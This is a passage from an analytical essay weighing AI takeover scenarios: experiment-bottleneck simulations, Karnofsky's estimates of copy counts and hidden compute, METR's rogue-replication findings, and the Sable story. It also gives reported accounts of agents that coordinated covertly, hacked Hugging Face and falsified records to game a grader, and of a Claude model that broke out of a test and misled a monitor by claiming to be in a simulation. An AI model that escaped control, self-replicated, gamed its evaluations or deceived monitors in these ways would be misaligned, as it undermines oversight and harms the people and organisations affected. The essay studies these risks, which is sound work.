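| Physical with authorizations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even an agent that always chooses perfectly needs 902 units of time in the physical domain, against 9.4 in the digital one. But Luuk built most of that gap into the simulation by making physical tests 100 times as long as digital ones. The agents confirm only about nine to twelve hypotheses per run, so 902 units is roughly the time it takes to run nine physical tests in a row.

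Nine tests could be fast or slow depending on how long each one takes, which the simulation cannot determine. If each test takes a month, the perfect agent needs nine months and the regular agent more than seven years. The perfect agent would finish in nine days if each test took a day, which is fast by Luuk's own definition.

Luuk also uses the first two scenarios to pose a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeover. A superintelligence has little advantage if the remaining problems are easy. If they are hard, its advantage is large, but mostly because the regular agent slows down, from 22 units to 98, while the superintelligence goes from 12 to 13. The dilemma is weak if tests are quick, because an AI that needs 13 tests where people need 98 has both a large lead and a short schedule. The schedule is long only if each test is slow, which was the original objection.

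### How long the tests take

The simulation uses a fixed time per test, which Luuk calls the model's "strongest structural commitment". One objection is that a superintelligence might invent faster methods of testing. Luuk replies that somebody would have to check a new method against known results, which also takes experiments. But Luuk concedes that later tests could then become much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

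The agents in the simulation also test one hypothesis at a time. Luuk discusses parallel tests only in the appendices, arguing that they produce more results per month without shortening the wait for any single result, and that later discoveries build on earlier ones. Large laboratories also need money and permission. All of this is true, but if tests can run in parallel, the minimum is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of tests that must run one after another, rather than 902 units. If the nine tests fell into three groups that could run side by side, the perfect agent would need about 300 units. Parallel testing would help a less intelligent AI even more, because it could test many bad ideas at the same time as the good ones.

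A laboratory run by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, shows roughly how much difference this makes. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the model to robots at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of making a standard test protein using cell machinery outside living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The robots tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cheapest mixture produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698.

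Each mixture was supposed to incubate for 20 hours. The 29,527 incubations would have taken 67 years one after another, but only five days if all the mixtures in each of the six rounds had incubated together. Incubation was therefore a small part of the six months. The staff also had to change stock solutions because identical samples gave very different results, buy ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improve the cell extract. More robots and better preparation could shorten much of that work, but they could not make a cell grow faster.

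This was a favourable case, however, because the process was already well known and each test gave a result within about a day. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the experiment covered one protein in one system and that people had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients. Some chemistry is faster still. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a robotic system that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Drug development is much slower. Luuk says that making a candidate drug takes days to weeks, toxicity tests weeks to months and clinical trials years. But the trials take so long largely because they have to show that a medicine is safe and effective in patients, and not every dangerous technology would have to meet that standard.

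Scientists report that the wait for experiments has become more important as AI has improved. In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that lab automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

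Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, although the company sells AI for research and is building automated laboratories. According to the paper, such laboratories should help, but cells still need time to grow and reactions need time to finish.

### Choosing and designing experiments

In Luuk's simulation, the agent uses intelligence only to pick from a list of hypotheses it is given. Raising b from 0.9 to a perfect 1 makes the agent only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast, which Luuk takes as a sign that further intelligence would add little. But this only shows that the simulation gives the agent nothing else to do with its intelligence. A real scientist can also think of a hypothesis that was not on the list, or see that one result settles several other questions.

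Scientists can also design tests that each rule out half of the remaining candidates. If one of 1,000 ingredients makes a reaction work and the ingredients don't interfere with each other, testing them in mixtures finds the right one in ten tests, even if nobody knows which ones are promising. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. Self-driving laboratories, in which software plans the experiments and robots carry them out, are well suited to this approach. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes them as a form of Bayesian active learning, in which the software assigns a probability to every hypothesis, updates it after each result and uses these probabilities to choose the next experiment.

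Luuk replies that a perfect chooser wastes almost no tests, so more informative tests could not improve on it by much. That is fair for a chooser that already knows which hypothesis is right, but no real AI does, as Luuk acknowledges in calling the perfect chooser unrealistically generous. For an AI that is unsure, informative tests may help more than good guesses. A test that confirmed several useful hypotheses at once would also reduce the minimum number of tests.

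The simulation also understates the AI's difficulties by assuming that tests never give a wrong answer. In 2023, an automated materials laboratory became well known for reportedly making 43 new materials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* reports that, after a correction in *Nature*, the result no longer counts as a settled discovery of 43 new materials, only as the production of target compounds under corrected criteria for identifying their structure. An AI that based its next steps on misread results would lose time, and a faster laboratory would also produce misread results faster.

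How well AI systems choose experiments today is uncertain. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. They graded the answers on 20 to 22 criteria drawn from what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though their answers after a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. These scores can't be read as values of b, because an answer can meet some of the criteria and still be wrong, and an experiment the laboratory didn't choose might have been better.

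Google DeepMind gives more encouraging examples from its own system, Co-Scientist. A team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. Co-Scientist was given the problem in 2024, before the team had published its answer, and within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the correct one ranked first. At Stanford, Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did. Google DeepMind chose which successes to report, so they are weak evidence of how well Co-Scientist does on average, but they show that an AI can sometimes choose better than an expert. They don't refute Luuk's main point, because it took experiments to find out which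 choices were right.

Luuk uses the Higgs boson to make that point about reasoning in general. Physicists predicted the particle in 1964 but detected it only in 2012, and Luuk counts a hypothesis as knowledge only once an experiment has confirmed it. But somebody planning an attack does not need knowledge in this strict sense. An AI could act on a design it thought 90% likely to work, if it judged the risk worth taking. Skipping experiments saves time, but it lowers the chance of success and risks a visible failure.

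### People at the bench

None of this helps an AI if the people doing the work can't carry out the experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of AI help for beginners, run in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together represented a workflow for producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

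The AI group did slightly better on most tasks and tended to get further before failing. Combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 times is compatible with either a substantial benefit or none.

Critics of takeover stories can cite this trial as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, but part of the failure came from wrong advice by the AI models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having planned the work correctly, of whom 12 succeeded. The new analysis found that only 29 had started the lab work with a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate of the hands-on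 part from 21% to as much as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice on a step that needed only a computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, but it would take a new trial to find out how much that changes people's results.

The trial also tested beginners, whereas an AI with money could hire experienced technicians, as Yudkowsky's story and many others assume. The results are therefore a better guide to what an isolated amateur can do than to what an AI could do with a professional laboratory. But using a professional laboratory would reintroduce the other forms of friction, because the AI would depend on staff who might notice what they were making.

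Robots could replace some of the staff. In September 2026, Chalmers, a Swedish university, announced a system that can identify questions about yeast biology, propose experiments, evaluate the results and refine its knowledge in a closed loop (*Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter*, 2026). But yeast is one of the best-studied organisms in biology. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that such laboratories show AI working within a limited apparatus and are not unattended general scientists. People also still repair the machines, as the title of Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) suggests.

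### The digital exception

Luuk's argument is weakest where the AI never needs a physical experiment. Breaking into computer networks, exploiting software faults and manipulating financial markets all allow trial and error at computer speed, with many attempts in parallel. Luuk accepts that T3a is plausible on these routes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast within science. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a proposed solution almost for free, so AI systems can generate and score huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

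For digital routes, Luuk therefore relies on blocking T4a, the quick step from knowledge to control, by putting physical or human checks in front of the most important actions, such as a hardware key or approval by several people. In the simulation, required authorizations cut the superintelligence's advantage over the regular agent in the digital domain from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that such checks slow a superintelligence disproportionately, because it wastes so little time elsewhere. In absolute terms, they add more time for the regular agent (56 units) than for the superintelligence (41 units). The superintelligence still finishes in about a third of the time, so the checks don't let human defenders catch up with it.

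The simulated agents also wait for permission every time, whereas a real AI might steal a password or deceive the person who gives approval. Luuk answers that deceiving one person would not be enough if several people had to approve an action separately and confirm it through different channels. Luuk concedes that such controls would be futile if every complex system contained a flaw that a superintelligence could find and use. The only remaining protection would then be an AI that did not want to misuse its power. But Luuk does not think superintelligence alone would make the controls futile, since the AI would also have to gain the access needed to exploit the flaw and act before the defenders responded.

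## Getting computers and staying hidden: a population of human-level AIs

The nanomachine story and Luuk's model both begin with a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs no cleverer than skilled people could take over, because there would be so many of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of capable humans on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation over the internet.

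Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* says people often dismiss AI risk because the scenarios contain so many "sci-fi" elements. This scenario may get a better hearing because it needs only money, servers, helpers and eventually weapons, not nanomachines. Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would turn on people. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and works out what could happen next.

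### Counting the copies

Karnofsky took his figures from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. He assumed that the first such AI would arrive around 2036 and could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training it would take 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. Whoever trained it could then use the same computers to run copies for a total of

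10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that this would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The result is very sensitive to both inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each AI takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and his training run is ten times as large as the report's central estimate of what would be available in 2036. The table shows how the result changes with these inputs. Its last row uses a training run about as large as outside analysts estimated for the largest runs of 2025.

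| Training run (operations) | Running one copy (operations per second) | Copies it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million (Karnofsky's figures) |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |

Karnofsky points out that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies than his own, because human-level AI would arrive later, after a larger training run. Conversely, if AI reaches human level early and with less training, its maker will have fewer computers to run it on. In the last row, the population is about the size of Google's workforce. The real number would be higher, because AI companies now also own many chips for serving customers, but it would take much longer to reach hundreds of millions.

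Karnofsky treated his figure as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thought this could quickly lead to billions of AIs, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

### From rented servers to a headquarters

In Karnofsky's main scenario, AIs become numerous mostly because people find it profitable to deploy them. Companies use them for research, trading and management, and perhaps to operate robots and military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait. Karnofsky compares them to a population that doesn't attack its government until it sees a real chance of winning. People occasionally catch an AI stealing or lying, but the world keeps using AI.

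The AIs' weakness is that most of them run in a few large data centres, which people could attack or switch off. Before they fight, they therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can safely run servers and factories. He suggests several ways to get one:

- Human collaborators could rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the authorities would see only human property.
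- AIs on a company's servers could appear to work for the company while they worked for themselves.
- AIs that already operated enough military equipment could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

From the headquarters, the AIs would make money, buy more computers, build factories and develop weapons, possibly including biological ones. Other countries might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small states today, especially if the scale of the threat was unclear. Eventually the AIs would either build enough military equipment to overpower everyone else or take control of equipment that others had built. AIs elsewhere would join in, including many that people relied on for defence.

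Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs only a few human-level AIs. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because a single escaped copy would have little competition for server space. Anyone who can rent enough computers can create many AIs, a situation that Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, described as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

In reply to objections, Karnofsky argues that if many companies and governments own AIs, their rivalry will not protect people from AIs that cooperate despite having different owners. He also expects warning signs but doubts that people would react in time, because a quiet revolution can turn into open fighting very quickly.

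### More researchers, slow weapons

James Fodor, a student from Melbourne who organises for the effective altruism movement, argued on the movement's forum in 2022 that this story, Yudkowsky's and one by Cotra all skip the practical questions. He doubted that an AI could manipulate large numbers of people, and he made two other objections about research and weapons.

Fodor's first objection is that adding researchers does not reliably speed up science. He wrote that the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without a clear change in the rate of scientific or economic progress. He also argued that population changes did not cause the end of the Islamic Golden Age or the start of the Scientific Revolution in Europe. Science often has to wait for better data or an earlier idea. Once that idea arrives, several people tend to make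 the next discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that there were already enough researchers.

He also rejected a comparison with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. A scientist can't do "research against itself" because the answers to scientific questions aren't contained in a fixed set of rules.

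A commenter replied that the number and intelligence of researchers are still major factors. As one piece of evidence, the commenter cited the experience curve, the tendency of prices and other measures of performance in many industries to improve predictably with investment and effort. The commenter also argued that a society of AIs would think and communicate much faster than a human one, so its ideas would build up faster too. A second commenter added that AIs would speed up evidence gathering and tool building as well as what people call science.

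The experience curve supports Fodor's argument almost as much as the commenter's. In the curve's usual form, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the fall is 20%, ten doublings cut the cost by about 90%, but total production must first grow roughly a thousandfold. This is learning by doing, which Fodor said takes time. The argument about faster communication is stronger, because people often spend years writing, reading and arguing between one discovery and the next.

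Fodor's figures for papers show that returns to research diminish, but not that they disappear. If the speed of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, a hundred times as many researchers would make research ten times as fast. That speedup would still be decisive in an arms race if only one side had it.

Fodor's second objection is that new weapons need precision factories, particular materials, repeated testing and workers with tacit knowledge. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. Fodor concluded that even an advanced AI would need years to build a nanofactory, and that secrecy would make the work harder.

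The first commenter compared engineers to video-game players. People who know a game thoroughly finish it much faster than merely good players, even without exploiting bugs. Like Yudkowsky, the commenter thought that a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments. The commenter estimated that getting from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots would take between a day and five years.

That reply relies on the superintelligence that Karnofsky had tried to do without. A better answer for his story is that the AIs don't need an F-35. A fighter has to keep its pilot alive and satisfy several armed services over decades, whereas Ukraine made more than two million small drones in 2024, with designs that changed from month to month. In Karnofsky's main scenario, owners would also have put many AIs to work openly in laboratories and factories. Fodor's objection is much stronger against AIs in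 hiding, which would have to buy equipment and materials without explaining what they were for. Even the second commenter, who thought Fodor had overstated the obstacles to faster science, agreed that developing major new technologies in secret would be difficult.

### The cost of a hidden population

Karnofsky thought that a "relatively modest amount of property" could house a huge population of AIs, perhaps underground. To check this, the table uses his own figure for the computing power needed to run a copy. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip since 2023, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it achieves a third of that in practice, it can run a little over three copies. The table also assumes that each chip rents for $3 an hour and uses 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, including the server and cooling.

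| Copies | Chips | Rent per year | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | $8 million | 0.4 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | $790 million | 42 megawatts |
| 1 million | 300,000 | $7.9 billion | 420 megawatts |
| 300 million | 90 million | $2.4 trillion | 126,000 megawatts |

A thousand copies of a human-level AI would look like a well-funded start-up. A million would need as much electricity as a very large data centre, and the company renting out the chips would know such a customer well. Three hundred million would use about a quarter as much electricity as the United States does on average, which is too much to hide. Newer chips are several times as efficient, and AIs might find ways to save much more. But even after a thousandfold improvement, 300 million copies would still use 126 megawatts.

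At these prices, a copy costs about 90 cents an hour. If it earned $50 an hour, it could pay for more than fifty others, which is why Karnofsky expected such rapid growth. But such high earnings are plausible only while human-level AIs are scarce. If companies were already running hundreds of millions of them, competition would push the price of their work down towards the cost of the computers, leaving the AIs little profit to spend on a headquarters. If there were few AIs, an escaped copy could earn much more, but its rapid growth would be easier to notice.

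An AI could get computing power from large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or from smaller firms that rent out chips. Karnofsky observed that customers generally don't have to appear in person to rent a server. But to run copies of itself on rented machines, the AI would first need its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. If a frontier model's weights take up 5 terabytes even when compressed, holding them in memory would take about eight servers with eight H100 chips each. At $3 per chip per hour, renting those servers would cost about $1.7 million a year.

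The other option is to pay the developer for each use of the model. The AI would not need the weights, but the developer could inspect its requests, limit them or cut it off. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran into such controls during an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Its team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in six days. Automatic filters against hacking obstructed the work until OpenAI gave the team access without them, and OpenAI also had to raise the team's usage limit tenfold. An AI in hiding could hardly ask for either change. Governments can also freeze accounts and block transfers, as Fodor noted.

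METR itself gave these barriers less weight in 2024, when it analysed "rogue replication", in which AI agents earn money, obtain computers and multiply outside human control. It found no decisive barrier. A small share of existing email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, basic identity checks would probably not stop the agents from getting chips, and competent agents could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities. But METR was unsure whether such agents would be an important source of danger. At the prices above, $300 million a year would pay for about 38,000 copies, enough to form a formidable criminal organisation but not to rival human civilisation.

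That analysis was about future systems. In early 2026 METR assessed a nearer danger, rogue deployments, in which agents run on an AI company's own computers without its permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a questionnaire. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they did not have the means to make these highly robust against active attempts to shut them down.

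80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that companies train agents to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. An agent might therefore take extra computing power to help it cheat on a hard task, without any wish to rule the world.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Within a few months, agents at OpenAI went further than this by breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Cotra, whose report supplied Karnofsky's numbers, and Hjalmar Wijk now work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

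On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began a series of hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep the agents apart, but some found they could leave each other messages on an internal system for downloading software. Many of these had a task that mistakes in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. On the evening of July 8, one of them asked for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

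Karnofsky had assumed that AIs would coordinate. Here they did so without anyone telling them to, and across two models. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. The agents introduced rules for who could change shared files, and could veto each other's plans. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in the test, because the results would help the others.

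They also made mistakes common in hurried human organisations. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague and set off an unintended action. Afterwards, several agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

The agents' largest mistake led them to carry out an unnecessary attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers to all their tasks. But they believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received perfect scores. Instead, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grading worked. Any of a thousand copies of a similar model could have questioned this false belief, but they shared it. This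 counts against the reply that copies can work in parallel, because adding copies helps less when they make the same errors.

Even so, the attack moved fast. The agents found working login details on July 10 and could read files on a Hugging Face server early the next morning. By the afternoon they could run their own programs there, and by early July 12 they had reached much more of the company's infrastructure, including private databases. They never found a general way to fool the grader during the days that Wijk and colleagues studied. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers, stopped at the same moment. The investigators did not learn why, but suspect that some outside process ended them.

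### How people found out

OpenAI had an early warning, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. *Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* (2026) recounts that two months before the attack, an agent left a note for others, though it thought the note would probably not reach them. On July 4 the agents used the software system so heavily that it failed, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some of its tests and replaced the system with a clean copy on July 6, erasing the messages. Two days later, new agents had also found each other.

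Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and acknowledged the intrusion on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own agents. Meanwhile, agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day as METR's.

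So the victim shut the agents out within about two days of the first serious breach. A plan that needed months of work would have to be less conspicuous. But these agents made little effort to hide from people, though they worked hard to deceive an automatic grader they imagined. About 7% of the records METR examined contained actions the agents had falsified, all of them apparently small tests. Agents that wanted to hide from their developers might use such abilities more carefully.

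Human conspiracies also fail because somebody talks. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, the forum version of Grace's essay, argued that large companies can hardly keep a massive conspiracy secret, whereas an AI that coordinates with itself does not have this problem. The July incident supports the comment. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join it, but the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human and only three to six that considered it. However, the agents left a written record of more than 70,000 messages and files, which investigators could read once they knew where to look.

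There was far too much of it for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers. They wrote that they could not rule out that the model had misled them. They noticed no lies, but it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Karnofsky had worried that the AIs helping people would side with the AIs attacking them. METR's investigation shows how people could come to depend on such helpers even without a war.

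At Anthropic, some incidents stayed hidden for much longer. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own records and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar severity.

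The fourth incident had therefore gone unnoticed at Anthropic for about seven months, although the company had the complete record and the model had not tried to conceal anything. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that block such actions as they happen, and these reliably caught the behaviour in tests. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the model, Claude Mythos 5, kept stating that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this.

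### What the agents did not attempt

The projects on OpenAI's message board were all ways to get a better score: changing the test programs, learning about the grader, falsifying records, and gaining the access needed to do these things. None was a plan to earn money or set up a permanent base. The agents came closest to the headquarters Karnofsky describes when they broke into somebody else's rented server and used it as a staging post until they lost access on July 13.

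Anthropic found even narrower aims in its incidents, each of which involved a single copy of Claude working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it gained to enter a security company's database. But it had earlier failed to pay for a phone number that it needed to open an email account, and had to find a free alternative, so it was still some way from being able to rent a data centre. Neither case shows what an AI would do if it wanted money and servers for their own sake, since these models were trying to finish a test.

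Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so such behaviour does not depend on a faulty connection.

Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Cotra said the agents had kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack a major warning shot and suggested it might be the last one people get. Karnofsky's prediction that there would be warning signs has come true. He also doubted that people would react in time. That question is still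 open, but OpenAI's first repair lasted only two days, which gives his doubt some support.

OpenAI's agents also held back from involving people. One had gained access to an email account and considered writing politely to a researcher to ask for a private dataset, but it first asked the other agents for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about how well such agents could recruit the human collaborators that Karnofsky's headquarters would need.

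## Recruiting people: the Sable story

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a longer takeover story in three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Sable, the AI in the story, deals with people at almost every stage, whereas OpenAI's agents dropped their one plan to write to a stranger.

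### Where Sable needs people

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the plot in detail. A company called Galvanic trains Sable and leaves it running overnight on 200,000 chips to work on mathematical problems. Sable concludes that it could achieve more without Galvanic's restrictions. It solves some of the problems in a way that will make the next round of training strengthen the habits it wants its later copies to have. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproven when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention.

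A few days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies on the customers' networks start working together, steal the model's weights and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips. Sable can't yet turn itself into a superintelligence, because further training might change its goals. It also has no factories or laboratories, so it gets what it lacks from people.

| What Sable needs | Who provides it | What they know |
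|---|---|---|
| Money and computers | Companies that hire copies of Sable as remote freelancers; victims of theft, fraud and blackmail | The employers think they have interviewed a person on video |
| A presence in the world | Lonely people it befriends; people who front its social media accounts; an intermediary who puts robots in a remote barn | Most don't know what they are part of |
| Laboratory work | Researchers who take bribes; foreign laboratories that it funds | They know about the money but not the purpose |
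| Companies | Galvanic, which releases a smaller model, Sable-mini, without noticing that Sable has replaced its weights; rival AI companies, whose staff Sable turns against their employers | They think they are running their own businesses |
| Labour after the pandemic | Survivors who keep power stations and other infrastructure running alongside robots | They think Sable-mini is helping them |

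The pandemic, which Sable secretly caused, breaks out about five months after Sable escapes. Governments and doctors turn to Sable-mini for treatments and give it every available chip. Within six months a tenth of humanity has died. So many workers are missing that nobody resists automation any more, and factories begin to make humanoid robots to replace them. Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable understands how its own mind works, makes itself a superintelligence and no longer needs people.

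This story has far more friction than the nanomachine story. It takes years, and Sable depends on thousands of people for most of that time. Almost none of them know they are helping an AI take over, which protects Sable.

### Arguing by story

On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" that showed how many options an escaped AI would have. They also find it plausible that Sable could become a superintelligence at once, but readers would have found such a fast story harder to believe. The only part of the story they present as a prediction is that humanity loses. They compare this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which anybody can predict that the program will win but nobody can predict its moves.

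Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defended the story in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply to Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* magazine. Harms pointed out that Sable uses no nanotechnology and doesn't rapidly improve itself until it already controls the planet. The authors did this deliberately, to show that their argument needs neither. Collier answered in the comments that the story still depends on a sudden jump, because in a single night Sable acquires both the desire and the ability to escape. She also doubted that intelligence is what limits success in biology, persuasion or prediction, and thought AIs could far surpass human experts and still be unable to take over the world.

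In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu object to the whole approach. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and wrote the essay to answer critics who say such work will destroy the world. They complain that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is fiction, and that the theory behind it makes no testable predictions about AI systems before superintelligence. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a logical argument about a future danger can be sound before anyone has observed the danger.

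The objection is fair about the probability of a takeover. One coherent story shows that an AI might not need nanomachines, but it doesn't show how often such plans would succeed. The chess comparison doesn't help estimate that, because we expect Stockfish to win because of its record in a huge number of earlier games, and no superintelligence has ever fought humanity. But parts of the Sable story can be tested on existing AI systems. Researchers can measure whether an AI persuades people, and companies can see what happens when they put one in charge of a business.

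### Intelligence and resources

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI to make fast progress over the next decade and accepts that people may struggle to control an AI's goals. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025), he says the book's argument is weakest in the step from intelligence to power. A small difference in skill can decide a chess game because the players begin with equal pieces, but a rogue AI would start with almost nothing, against governments and companies that already control the world's resources and don't want to give them up.

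Chess programs can overcome some material disadvantage. Leela, one of the strongest, has beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. But any program would lose with a large enough handicap, so Sable's chances depend on how far behind it starts.

Sable is not very far behind in money. Renting 2,000 chips at the earlier rate of $3 an hour each would cost about $53 million a year, which Sable could cover with about 530 full-time remote jobs at $50 an hour. By Karnofsky's figures, the same chips could run more than 6,000 human-level copies of Sable, so the jobs would take up only a small part of its time.

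North Korea already earns money this way with human workers, who apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. United Nations experts have estimated that they bring in between $250 million and $600 million a year, roughly five to eleven times the cost of Sable's chips. So the first row of the table is the easiest to believe, if employers still pay human wages for work that an AI can do.

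Lee's second argument uses one of the book's own claims against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can't predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Lee agrees, and asks why a superintelligence should then be able to predict what a redesigned organism will do. He thinks wars, elections and cultures are similarly unpredictable. He concludes that an AI would have to experiment, which would slow it down.

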